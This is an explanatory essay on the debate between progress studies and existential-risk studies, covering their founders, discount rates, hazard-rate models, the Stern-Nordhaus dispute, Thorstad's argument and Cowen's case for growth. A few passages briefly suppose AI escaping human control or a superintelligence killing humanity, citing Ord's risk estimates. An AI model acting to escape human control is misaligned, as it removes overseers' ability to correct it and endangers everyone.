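# Progress Studies and Existential-Risk Studies on Speed versus Safety

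## The two movements and what they agree on

Progress studies is a movement of writers, researchers and company founders who study why science, technology and economies advance, with the aim of speeding up those advances. Existential-risk studies is a field of research that aims to prevent catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. The two share many people and a similar temperament. For some years their members have argued, mostly publicly and politely, over whether faster progress or safety should take priority.

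### Progress studies

Progress studies takes its name from *We need a new science of progress* (2019), an essay that Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published in The Atlantic that July. By progress they meant the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organizational advancement that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complained that knowledge about its causes is scattered across disciplines. For example, several fields study how to find and train the most talented students. Psychometricians know which tests predict success, sociologists know how people find talent through networks, and economists such as Raj Chetty know which backgrounds produce innovators, but these researchers don't necessarily go to the same conferences or publish in the same journals. Collison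 and Cowen wanted a single field that would bring this knowledge together and use it to speed progress up.

This drew a flurry of indignation from scholars who thought the field already existed, according to the economist Diane Coyle (2019). Cowen replied on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that the essay discusses its antecedents in at least nine paragraphs.

People outside the universities were more welcoming. The responses that Collison has collected on his website include a new online magazine, Works in Progress, and a newsletter on the economics of innovation. Jason Crawford, who became the main organizer, had spent 18 years as a software engineer, manager and startup founder, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Jason Crawford*. He founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that trains writers, runs an online forum and holds a yearly conference. Collison and Cowen advise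 the institute. More than 350 people came to its *Progress Conference 2025* in Berkeley. The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on existential risk. The institute invited libertarians, left-leaning advocates of building more, and members of the rival camp.

This mixed group is united partly by gratitude for the progress of the last two centuries and partly by a worry that it is ending. About a week after the Atlantic essay, Cowen and Southwood (2019) published a long paper on that worry, *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* Some of the best-known evidence comes from the economists Bloom, Jones, Webb and Van Reenen. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?* recounts their finding that each doubling in the density of computer chips now takes some 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, with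 similar trends in agriculture and medicine. This is evidence that each advance takes more researchers, not necessarily that there are fewer advances. Chips kept improving because the industry kept hiring. But the worry is reasonable, because no industry can keep multiplying its researchers by 18 every half-century.

### Existential-risk studies

Existential-risk studies has an older founding text, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they reach and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk threatens everyone and allows no recovery. Bostrom defines it as one where the bad outcome would either destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, because humanity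 could eventually recover from either. The definition does cover some outcomes in which nobody dies, such as a world permanently stuck at a low level of technology.

Societies learned to live with fires, epidemics and car accidents by suffering them and adjusting. Bostrom thought existential risks needed their own study because no one could adjust after extinction.

*The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, brought existential risk to a wide public. The title is Ord's name for the period since the invention of nuclear weapons, in which the dangers humanity creates far exceed the natural ones. Humans have lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes for some 200,000 years, so the risk per century from those must be small. In an interview with Lofthouse (2020), *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord put the chance that humanity does not make it through the next hundred years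 at about one in six. He put the risk from artificial intelligence that escapes human control at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from climate change at one in a thousand.

These numbers are widely quoted, and people often read too much into them. They are one careful person's judgment about an event that has never happened, so there is no past record to check them against. Ord warned in the book, in a passage that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reproduces, that they indicate only an order of magnitude. The one-in-six estimate also assumes that humanity will recognize the danger and act on it. If humanity carries on as before, Ord puts the risk about twice as high. Other well-known estimates don't contradict his. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization even odds in 2003, but he was counting collapses from which people might recover.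 Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the risk below 25 percent, but he set no time limit. In *The Precipice Revisited*, about four years after the book, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear weapons had risen, while for pandemics and AI he saw changes in both directions.

Ord is also the field's clearest link to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members give a large share of their income, perhaps a tenth, to highly effective charities. The movement's early concern was global poverty, but since about 2014 a growing part of it has turned to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main moral consideration in what we do now.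 That view leads easily to a concern with existential risk. The shift continues in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which argues that the movement should adopt as a mission the safe passage to a society with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Many effective altruists still work on poverty or animal welfare, and the longtermists are the ones who argue with progress studies.

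### A car on a highway

In 2021 Crawford asked effective altruists to help him find where the two sides really disagree. He compared humanity to passengers in a car on the highway of progress. Both sides think the trip is good and that faster is better, so long as the car does not crash. The existential-risk people believe the car is barely under control, so they want better steering before anyone accelerates, and perhaps some braking. The progress people believe the car is already slowing down. They want to get it moving again, and they regard steering as necessary but secondary. Crawford added that other passengers are shouting to stop or turn back, and complained that his friends on the safety side never seemed to notice them.

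The highway analogy is good except that more speed on a real highway nearly always means more danger, and whether this is true of technology is one of the main things in dispute. Crawford himself doubted it. He wrote that same year that speeding up may be the best way to lower the risks, because it brings more knowledge, infrastructure and wealth to meet them.

In *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021), Max Daniel, who then worked with Ord, found that the two sides almost entirely agree about the past. Both regard the Industrial Revolution as an enormous gain in human wellbeing that most people undervalue. But effective altruists would also count as great turning points the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb, which first gave humanity the means to destroy itself. Progress people fear that growth will fade. Longtermists worry less about that, partly because they expect AI to speed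 up growth whatever anyone does, and worry more that somebody will mismanage the acceleration. (Crawford later drew a similar contrast in Collier and Crawford, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, where he called progress fragile and said the other side treats it as almost unstoppable.) Longtermists usually complain that progress people are too indiscriminate in their optimism, and progress people reply that the risks are either unreal or impossible to reduce except by encouraging innovation in general.

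Daniel admitted that his summary left out differences in ethics and why some progress people put the risks so much lower. Crawford called the summary a good characterization and added some of his own ethical views. He cares more about actual lives than potential ones, and he distrusts any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge number of future people.

### Common ground

The two movements' founding texts disagree less about technology than the quarrel suggests. Bostrom wrote that we should not blame technology for the great risks, even though it creates most of them. His definition of existential disaster includes humanity never developing further, so humanity cannot avoid one without technology. On the progress side, Crawford rejected effective accelerationism, a loose online movement in favor of technology at full speed, in *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the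 future*, and insisted that "safety is a part of progress". Ordinary members of the progress movement seem to agree. The blogger Scott Alexander went to the first progress conference, in 2024, expecting natural accelerationists. In an account reprinted by the Roots of Progress Institute, he wrote that most of the people he talked to were worried about AI safety but still supported AI, a little awkwardly. He acknowledged that he may have talked to an unusual sample.

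Both sides also take the long run seriously. In a 1992 paper, Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit, who later taught Ord, argued against giving wellbeing less weight merely because it lies in the future. Crawford wants civilization to last for millions or billions of years.

*The Crux*, a reply to Crawford's question, argues that the two movements hardly disagree. In its view, nobody would favor faster progress if we knew it would soon bring the apocalypse, nobody would object if we knew it would prevent one, and the remaining differences are mostly of mood and emphasis. This seems half right. People who share all their goals can still disagree about what to do next, and a young scientist choosing a career or a government setting a research budget has to decide. *The Crux* also concedes that someone willing to work on either growth or safety should choose safety, which many in the progress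 movement would dispute.

### The basic tools

Much of the argument runs on a handful of ideas from probability and ethics.

The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability:

$$EV = p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + \dots$$

*The Crux* compares two hypothetical sets of policies. The slow set gives growth of 1 percent a year and a 2 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years, while the fast set gives growth of 2.5 percent and a 1 percent chance. Survivors go on to found a vast and lasting civilization with value V. The expected value of the slow policies is 0.02V plus the value of the first thousand years, and that of the fast policies is 0.01V plus the value of a richer thousand years. If V is large enough, the slow policies have a much higher expected value. Yet extinction is by far the most likely outcome under both, and in that outcome people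 would have lived much better under the fast policies. Someone who goes by expected value will therefore choose the slow policies, and someone who goes by the most probable future will choose the fast ones, even if they agree on all the facts.

The hazard rate, written δ, is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet:

$$\delta_t = P(\text{catastrophe in year } t \mid \text{none before})$$

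To survive two years, humanity has to survive the first and then the second, so the chances multiply: (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂). When δ is small, 1 − δ is very nearly e to the power −δ, and multiplying powers of e means adding the exponents. We can therefore simply add the hazard rates up. The total is the cumulative risk H, and the probability of survival S follows from it:

$$H = \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3 + \dots \qquad\qquad S = e^{-H}$$

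With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, H reaches 0.1 after a century and the chance of survival, S, is about 90 percent. After a thousand years, H is 1 and S is 37 percent. Ord's estimate of one in six for the century corresponds to an H of about 0.18. If that level of danger lasted a thousand years, S would fall to 16 percent. H can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. The reference scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a model of a period of rapid AI development, has an H of log 4, or about 1.39, which gives a one in four chance of survival. Halving every hazard in that scenario raises the chance to one in two.

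If the hazard rate stays fixed at any level above zero, then over an unlimited future H grows without end and S goes to zero. Humanity has a chance of lasting only if the hazard falls fast enough for H to stay finite. Suppose this century's H is Ord's 0.18 and each later century's is half the one before. The total then never exceeds 0.37, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 69 percent. This is why the idea of a time of perils, a dangerous period followed by safety, matters so much to both camps.

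The last pair of tools is ethical. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist already. An impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist. If *u* stands for how well a person's life goes, the simplest versions are:

$$W_{\text{person-affecting}} = E\Big[\sum_{\text{people alive now}} u\Big] \qquad W_{\text{impersonal}} = E\Big[\sum_{\text{all who ever live}} u\Big]$$

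where E again means expected value. Bostrom noticed in 2002 how far apart these can be. Imagine that humanity passes smoothly into a far better condition, with much longer lives and much greater abilities, but eighty years from now. By the impersonal standard that is a triumph. By the other it is close to a disaster, because almost everyone now alive will have died before it comes. He called this a profound problem and left it unsolved.

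### The questions in dispute

Whether to favor speed or safety is too large a question to answer all at once, so it helps to divide it into smaller ones, starting with what growth and survival are worth and then asking how each affects the other.

1. Should a benefit count for less because it comes later, or only because the future may never arrive?
2. How much is a higher growth rate worth if it compounds for centuries, as Cowen argues in his book *Stubborn Attachments*?
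3. If every later advance came a year sooner, how much better would the whole future be?
4. What does delay cost the people who are alive now?
5. How large a risk of extinction could higher living standards justify?
6. Does the danger come from having a technology, or from developing it?
7. Do societies buy enough safety as they grow richer?
8. How far can we rely on the record of inventions that made life safer?
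9. Is a lasting halt in progress dangerous in its own right?
10. Can anyone speed up the protective technologies and hold back the dangerous ones?
11. What should people do if nobody can estimate the risk?
12. How fast, given all this, should AI development go?

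## Discount rates and the chance that the future does not arrive

Economists compare benefits at different dates using a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year it lies in the future. Over long periods, small differences in the rate have enormous effects. A million dollars five centuries from now is worth about $6,700 today at 1 percent a year, but only about a thousandth of a cent at 5 percent. Applying the 5 percent rate to everything more or less settles the argument between speed and safety, since nothing that happens after the first few centuries can matter much. It is therefore important to know why the rate is above zero at all.

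### The Ramsey rule

The standard way to break down the discount rate goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published a theory of saving in 1928. An extra dollar of consumption t years from now will do less good if people are richer by then. Economists usually take the value of a little more consumption to be c^(−γ), where c is what a person already consumes and γ is the curvature of utility. Someone twice as rich gains half as much from the dollar if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. If consumption grows at a rate g, the dollar does e^(−γgt) times as much good as it would today.

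Somebody who also counts wellbeing for less merely because it comes later, at a rate of pure time preference ρ, multiplies by e^(−ρt). And the dollar does no good unless there are people to spend it, which has a probability of e^(−δt) if the hazard rate δ is constant. Multiplying all this together adds up the exponents, so the discount rate R is

$$R = \rho + \gamma g + \delta$$

Many textbooks leave out δ or fold it into ρ, and this has caused a good deal of confusion.

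Growth and the hazard rate are facts about the world, though they are hard to forecast. Pure time preference is an ethical judgment, and no measurement could show that a person born in 2300 matters less than one born in 2000. The curvature of the utility function is partly a fact and partly an ethical judgment, because it reflects both how much people gain from extra money and how much we mind one generation being richer than another.

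The growth term applies to money and the things money buys, but not to wellbeing itself. A rich patient in 2300 would care less than we do about an extra hundred dollars, but a painful disease would hurt them just as much. Extinction takes away whole lives, so the growth term drops out of the argument about existential risk, leaving ρ and δ.

Over long periods, a positive ρ makes future deaths count for very little. At 1.5 percent a year, one death today outweighs about 1,800 deaths five hundred years from now. Cowen and Parfit rejected pure time preference in their 1992 paper, and Cowen's case for growth depends on a rate near zero. Most longtermists agree with him, so the best-known writers in the two camps don't disagree about pure time preference. Economists who advise governments, however, have disagreed about it for decades.

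### Stern and Nordhaus

The most famous quarrel followed the 2006 Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government. The Review called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. It held that the only good reason to discount future wellbeing is the possibility that humanity goes extinct from some outside cause, and it put that possibility at 0.1 percent a year. In the Ramsey rule, it set ρ at zero, δ at 0.1 percent and γ at 1.

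Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that this near-zero rate produced most of the Review's alarming results. Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, pointed to the Review's own high-warming scenario, in which average losses stay below 1 percent of world output until the middle of this century, then climb to 2.9 percent by 2100 and 13.8 percent by 2200. Yet the Review summarizes these losses as equal to losing 14.4 percent of consumption every year, starting now. Most of that figure comes from damage more than two centuries away. He also fairly criticized the 0.1 percent as "only vaguely justified by extinction estimates".

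To show where such a rate leads, Nordhaus imagined that scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate that will cost 0.01 percent of output every year from 2200 onward. He calculated that, on the Review's assumptions, people today should pay up to 15 percent of a year's world consumption, some $7 trillion, to remove it, which he thought absurd. (The bare formula gives closer to 8 percent, which is still large.) The result is less absurd than it looks, because the wrinkle would affect everyone who lives after 2200. If the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, the small annual loss can be expected to continue for about a thousand years.

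Nordhaus chose his values to match market returns. In Ramsey's theory the return on capital should equal ρ + γg, so anyone who chooses ρ and γ is also predicting a rate of return that we can observe. If capital earns 5.5 percent and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, ρ has to be 3.5 percent when γ is 1, and 1.5 percent when γ is 2. The 2007 version of his climate model, DICE, uses the second pair of values. At the same 2 percent growth, Stern's values give a discount rate of 2.1 percent and the DICE values give 5.5 percent. Preventing a million dollars of damage a century from now therefore justifies spending about $122,000 today on Stern's values, and about $4,100 on the DICE values.

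Nordhaus's market argument has some force for ordinary climate damage, and it is best limited to that problem. If capital earns 5.5 percent, investing a dollar for the people of 2200 may help them more than spending it on cutting emissions. But no investment fund can compensate people for extinction. Observed interest rates also reflect how people weigh the present against their own future and perhaps their children's, so they are poor evidence of what anyone owes to people in the thirtieth century.

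### Why hazard is different from impatience

Set ρ at zero, then, and see what the hazard does alone. With a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has, as we saw, a 90 percent chance of surviving a century. A benefit that arrives every year for as long as people last is worth

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\delta t}\,dt = \frac{1}{\delta}$$

years of that benefit, which here is 1,000. At a hazard of 1 percent, the chance of surviving the century falls to 37 percent and the endless benefit is worth only 100 years. Ord's one in six for the century, if it never changed, would make it worth about 550.

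In these sums, a 1 percent hazard and a 1 percent rate of impatience reduce the value of future benefits equally, but people can change only the hazard. Suppose a program could permanently halve the hazard from 0.1 to 0.05 percent a year. With no impatience, the value of the endless benefit would double from 1,000 years to 2,000. With impatience of 1 percent a year, it would rise only from 91 years to 95. That gain is hardly worth the effort, so impatience is a reason to care little about survival.

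The Stern Review could treat the hazard of extinction as fixed because it evaluated climate policies that it assumed would not affect that hazard. A plan to prevent extinction would reduce the hazard, so anyone evaluating it should discount its benefits only for the danger that would remain after it had worked. It is therefore a mistake to argue that preventing extinction has little value because the future is so unlikely to arrive without the plan. In the example, the remaining 0.05 percent hazard limits the value to 2,000 years.

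### A constant hazard and a falling one

So far we have assumed a constant hazard, but over long periods, whether the hazard stays constant matters more than its starting level. The table gives the chance of survival for hazards that all begin at 0.1 percent a year.

| Hazard after t years | 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 0 |
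| 0.1% ÷ (1 + t/100) | 93% | 63% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.1% ÷ (1 + t/100)² | 95% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

After a century, the three rows are hard to tell apart. After ten thousand years, humanity is almost certainly extinct in the top row and very probably alive in the bottom one. The middle row shows that the hazard can fall forever and still not fall fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that anyone who thinks the hazard is high today can hope for a long future only by hoping that the danger is temporary.

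Uncertainty about the hazard also lowers the long-run discount rate, even if the true hazard is constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, uses the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. Suppose we find Stern's 0.1 percent and a rate of 0.01 percent equally believable. We should then average the chances of survival under the two rates, not the rates themselves. An endless yearly benefit is worth 1,000 years of that benefit if Stern's rate is right and 10,000 if the lower rate is, so its expected value is 5,500 years. Discounting at the average rate of 0.055 percent would give only about 1,800 years.

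This is because the more dangerous world contributes little to the sum. If people are still around in ten thousand years, they almost certainly live in the safer one, and the rate that applies to them is close to 0.01 percent. Economists make the same argument about interest rates. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was skeptical of Stern's low rate but also thought economists are much less sure of the right rate than they admit.

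### Thorstad's argument

Many people who want to put safety first believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad, who teaches at Vanderbilt University, argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first belief undermines the second. The points above may therefore favor people who worry about extinction less than they seem to.

His starting point is a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human life has value v, each carries the same risk r of extinction, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. (This r is a chance per century, where δ was a chance per year.) Let V be the expected value of the whole future. With probability 1 − r we get through this century, collect v, and face a future just like the one we faced before, which is again worth V. So

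$$V = (1-r)(v+V), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V = \frac{1-r}{r}\,v$$

If we removed all of this century's risk and left every later century's risk unchanged, we would be certain to get v this century and would then have a future worth V. The total would be v + V, so the gain is v, whatever the value of r.

At a risk of 20 percent the future is worth 4v, and making this century perfectly safe raises it to 5v. At a risk of 0.1 percent the future is worth 999v, and perfect safety this century raises it to 1,000v. When the risk is high there is more of it to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly, so removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv whatever the level of risk. A cut of one percentage point is worth less to a pessimist, who thinks the risk is high. Cutting the risk from 20 percent to 19 is worth 0.05v, while cutting it from 2 percent to 1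 is worth ten times as much.

Being unsure which constant level of risk is right does not raise the value of perfect safety this century. That value is v at every level, so its average is also v.

Thorstad then considers two assumptions that might help the pessimists. The first is that later centuries are better than this one. If value grows in a straight line, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, then cutting this century's 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth half a century like the present one. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 such centuries, and with the cube, about 60. The second assumption is that we can lower the risk in every century at once. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century like the present one, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45. These are large gains, but they are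 far smaller than the trillions of future lives that longtermists often mention.

Exponential growth is the exception, because with a 20 percent risk per century, the sum becomes infinite once value grows by 25 percent a century, or only about 0.22 percent a year. Thorstad answers that no such growth can last. If income per person rose by 2.1 percent a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. He adds that wellbeing doesn't rise in proportion to income. Elon Musk is over a million times richer than Thorstad but presumably not a million times better off. His answer seems right about growth that goes on forever, but it leaves open how much a few centuries of growth are worth.

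Critics of longtermism can also use the argument to discount the far future without defending impatience, because a constant existential risk of 20 percent per century is enough by itself to justify the discount.

### If the danger passes

What would rescue the pessimists is a time of perils. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and much lower afterwards, and write V_safe for the value of the future once the danger has passed. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

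$$f v\,[1-(1-r)^N] + f r (1-r)^{N-1}\, V_{\text{safe}}$$

The first term can never exceed v. The second can be huge, because V_safe is huge when later risks are tiny, but it shrinks quickly as N grows. With r at 20 percent and a later risk of 0.1 percent a century, a 10 percent cut in risk now is worth 16v if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten, and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend almost anything to survive the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time.

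Thorstad doubts that our position is like the weekend. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so powerful, and later technology will be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how this would cut the risk a thousandfold. Uniting the world under one government would help, but Thorstad estimates that leaders who now govern a twentieth of the world's people would then care at most twenty times as much about extinction. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in ten thousand per century, and settlers could carry a plague made by terrorists to Mars. Thorstad also criticizes Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, in which richer societies buy more safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their later joint model meets his objections.

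### Replies

The most effective reply is that a time of perils, though unproven, greatly raises the value of safety even if it is unlikely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural catastrophes is below one in 870,000 a year. If man-made dangers ended after two centuries, leaving only the natural ones, V_safe would be at least 8,700 centuries, and eliminating a 20 percent risk this century would be worth about 1,400v. Someone who gives this scenario a 5 percent chance, and otherwise accepts Thorstad's constant risk, should value perfect safety this century at about 70v, or about 15v if the chance is 1 percent. The chance has to fall below roughly one in 1,400 before the simple model's answer of v dominates, so calling the evidence inconclusive, as Thorstad does, is not enough to support that answer.

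*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues for giving this possibility 5 or 10 percent because some dangers come only once. An artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, may be impossible, may kill us when it arrives, or may arrive without killing us. If we survive its arrival, we may not have to face that danger again, and a benign superintelligence might permanently suppress the other risks. When a commenter asked why the figure was 5 percent and not 0.5 or 50, the answer was that it was a subjective judgment.

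Thorstad is critical of judgments of this kind. In an interview with Pierson and Gibert, *David Thorstad* (2025), he said that the time of perils lacks the sort of evidence that attracted him to effective altruism's work on poverty. He has a point, since it is a strong claim that risk will soon fall by orders of magnitude and stay there forever, and it is easy to write down 5 percent without evidence. But his paper expressly sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils, which many pessimists would rely on most. Risk also doesn't change purely at random, because people don't want to die and will keep trying to reduce it. For both reasons, one in 1,400 looks too low.

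The danger also need not last for centuries. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* points out that a model with century-long steps can't represent dangers that play out over shorter periods, such as those from AI. If most of the risk falls in the next few decades, our situation is close to that of the weekend patient.

None of this brings back the astronomical figures. If the later risk settles at 1 percent a century, which would be a great achievement by Ord's reckoning, then removing this century's 20 percent is worth about 16v even if the peril lasts only two centuries. Reaching billions of centuries' worth of value requires near-perfect safety, settlement of the stars, or both. A pessimist who expects the danger to continue indefinitely should find progress studies rather attractive. Like the patient with a year to get through, the pessimist should put more weight on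 how well people live in the meantime.

Still, v is a century of life for everyone on Earth, so securing even a tenth of it would be worth a great deal of money. Thorstad accepts that some work against existential risk may be justified by its benefits to people alive today, and he told Pierson and Gibert that effective altruists had been right about preventing pandemics. He doesn't share the pessimists' view that the risk is very high.

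## Tyler Cowen's case for sustained growth

Tyler Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* is the fullest philosophical defense of economic growth from within the progress movement. Stripe Press, the publishing arm of Patrick Collison's company, published it in October 2018, after Cowen had worked on it off and on for twenty years. The title refers to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights, which he thinks a society should never give up. The book is partly an answer to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which argued against discounting the future but did not discuss economic growth.

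### The argument

Cowen's *The Case for the Longer Term* (2019), which summarizes the book and opened a debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound, begins with an old problem in economics. Nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. Cowen argues that the weighing is easy when differences in wealth are large. For example, almost anyone would be better off in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, and in Denmark today than in Denmark in 1930.

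Cowen defines wealth more broadly than GDP. His measure, which he calls Wealth Plus, also counts leisure, a sustainable environment and other good things that GDP leaves out. He thinks rich societies offer benefits besides happiness, such as greater creativity, kinder workplaces and more chances to read and travel.

His second premise is that growth compounds. If one economy grows faster than another by x a year, then after t years it has pulled ahead by a factor of

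$$e^{xt}$$

An economy that grows two percentage points faster each year will, after about 55 years, have three times the income it would otherwise have had. If the United States had grown one point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, its income in 1990 would have been about 30 percent of its actual level, making Americans as poor as Mexicans. Cowen compares this kind of growth to the Crusonia plant, an imaginary crop that grows forever, which he took from the economist Frank Knight. A well-run modern economy is the closest real equivalent, because people seldom lose good ideas and can build on them.

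Cowen's third premise, which he and Parfit defended in 1992, is that we should reject pure time preference. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, from Conversations with Tyler, he illustrates this with astronauts who leave Earth at close to the speed of light and return in the distant future, having aged very little. It would be absurd to take less care over their safety because their ship was faster. For Cowen, it is enough that a much better future can carry decisive weight in our decisions now, so he doesn't insist on a discount rate of exactly zero.

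Cowen concludes that societies should maximize the rate of sustainable growth, and should treat this as a rule, because each exception deprives later generations of so much. Rights limit what anyone may do to follow the rule. For example, nobody may torture and kill innocent people to raise GDP. Cowen says little about which rights exist and calls the idea a placeholder.

Cowen argues for sustainable growth, which excludes growing quickly and then collapsing. His rule therefore includes protecting the environment, preventing wars and keeping civilization stable, so he doesn't simply favor speed over safety.

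The rule requires little of most people beyond working hard, saving, looking after their families and being a bit more ambitious. The philosopher Agnes Callard objected that Cowen had started from a radical premise, that the distant future matters as much as the present, and ended up defending the status quo. Cowen answered in Cato Unbound (2019) that there is no reason to think the status quo already maximizes sustainable growth.

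### Can policy change the growth rate?

Cowen's conclusion depends on reforms that raise the growth rate, but most of his evidence concerns the level of income. A reform that permanently makes everyone 10 percent richer still leaves them 10 percent richer after seven centuries, while one that adds a percentage point to annual growth leaves them about 1,100 times richer. Cowen told Wiblin that countries that did well several hundred years ago still tend to do well, and he cited a paper linking a region's prosperity today to its prosperity in the year 500. This suggests that gains last but doesn't show that they keep multiplying.

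Cowen's favorite example, South Korea, grew quickly by adopting methods that richer countries already had, and such growth slows as a country catches up. By his rough estimate, new technology accounts for only about one percentage point of the world's 4.8 percent annual growth, and better management and institutions account for much of the rest. For poor countries, then, his case is very strong, because tripling incomes within a lifetime is clearly an enormous good even without a theory about the distant future.

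Rich countries have to find new ideas to grow, and it is much less clear that policy can permanently speed this up. Chad Jones, who helped produce the finding about computer chips and researchers, treats population as the main driver of growth. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cowen rejected this as too simple, since the world's effective population has grown a great deal while many fields have not become more innovative. His objection is also a reason to doubt that anyone knows how to raise the growth rate.

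Cowen admits that economists know better how to damage growth than how to increase it. The best available idea might have a 2 percent chance of being right, compared with 1 percent for each of its rivals. He advises building good institutions, which should help in many possible futures. He considers the book's weakest point to be that progress may not last. If societies tend to fall back to where they were, the benefits of growth are temporary and the argument fails.

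Robin Hanson, Cowen's colleague at George Mason, finds the book's practical advice too thin. In his Overcoming Bias piece *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Hanson observed that the advice amounts to more investment and growth. He offered a longer list, including an end to inheritance taxes, twenty-year terms in Congress, presidents for life, and investment funds that could reinvest their profits until they owned most of the world. He asked whether people who say they care about future generations would accept these. Cowen replied that he had already endorsed much of the list, though not presidents for life, and that he wanted readers to stop obsessing over particular policies. This answer is disappointing because Cowen himself wants policy to maximize something.

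### Do people care about the distant future?

Hanson also doubted the moral premise, arguing that most people act as though they care little about the distant future and can do so without contradicting themselves. He added that Cowen had shown almost no interest in Hanson's work on the subject in the twenty years they had known each other.

This is probably right about how people behave. It doesn't refute Cowen, who is arguing about what people ought to care about, but it does mean his argument will mostly persuade those who already agree. For everyone else, Cowen suggested to Wiblin that they imagine their ancestors of a thousand years ago had been content with a growth rate one percentage point lower, which would have left us all extremely poor today.

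Cowen's example gives an implausible result when applied to the past thousand years. Income per person grew by well under half a percent a year on average over that period, so one percentage point less growth would have shrunk it almost to nothing. Steady growth of around 2 percent a year is only about two centuries old, and only in the richest countries, which is a short record for planning the next thousand years.

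### Diminishing returns

In his reply to Cowen, the sociologist Joshua Kim accepted the arithmetic of compounding but used it to argue against Cowen's conclusion. He expected American income per person to rise from about $60,000 to nearly $90,000 by 2050, even at less than 2 percent growth. If our grandchildren will be so much richer than we are anyway, he asked, why make them richer still when the money could pay for community colleges or a $15 minimum wage today?

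Cowen answered that global income inequality has been falling for decades, and that growth would do more for the poor than redistribution. In the interview he added that rich countries buy poor countries' exports and share technology with them. These are good reasons to want growth now, but Kim was asking about people who will already be rich.

Compounding is also much less impressive when we measure wellbeing instead of money. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, which is the case when γ, the curvature of utility, is 1, then exponential income growth raises wellbeing only linearly. With a higher γ, wellbeing levels off. Cowen expects it to level off eventually. When Wiblin asked whether technology could make life a hundred or a thousand times better, Cowen guessed it could become twice as good and quite a bit longer.

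Cowen accepts that someone who cares only about happiness has only modest reasons to want wealth beyond a comfortable level. He thinks the reasons are much stronger for a pluralist, who also values beauty, discovery and justice for their own sake. That may be true, but the growth figures measure income, and nobody has shown that beauty or justice compounds at 2 percent a year. Leisure can't, because a day has only 24 hours. Hanson complained that Wealth Plus includes any good thing a reader might want, so that no one can object that growth will harm something they value. Defining Wealth Plus so broadly makes the first premise easier to defend but the second harder.

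### Survival against growth

The most serious objection comes from people who agree with Cowen that the future should not be discounted. If the future may also be long, a small improvement in humanity's odds of survival can outweigh any gain from growth, as in the earlier example of slow and fast policies.

Eli Dourado, formerly of the Mercatus Center, which Cowen directs, put a version of this to him in Cato Unbound. He described an action with a 50 percent chance of tripling the world's wealth and a 50 percent chance of destroying civilization. The expected gain is 50 percent of the world's current wealth, yet Dourado assumed that Cowen would refuse. But a society that refused every gamble could hardly grow at all, so it must be only somewhat averse to risk, and Dourado wanted to know how much. It might refuse any risk of annihilation and ignore all other risks, or it might build a degree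 of caution into Wealth Plus itself. He also wondered whether losing our civilization might be a little less terrible if the universe contains many others.

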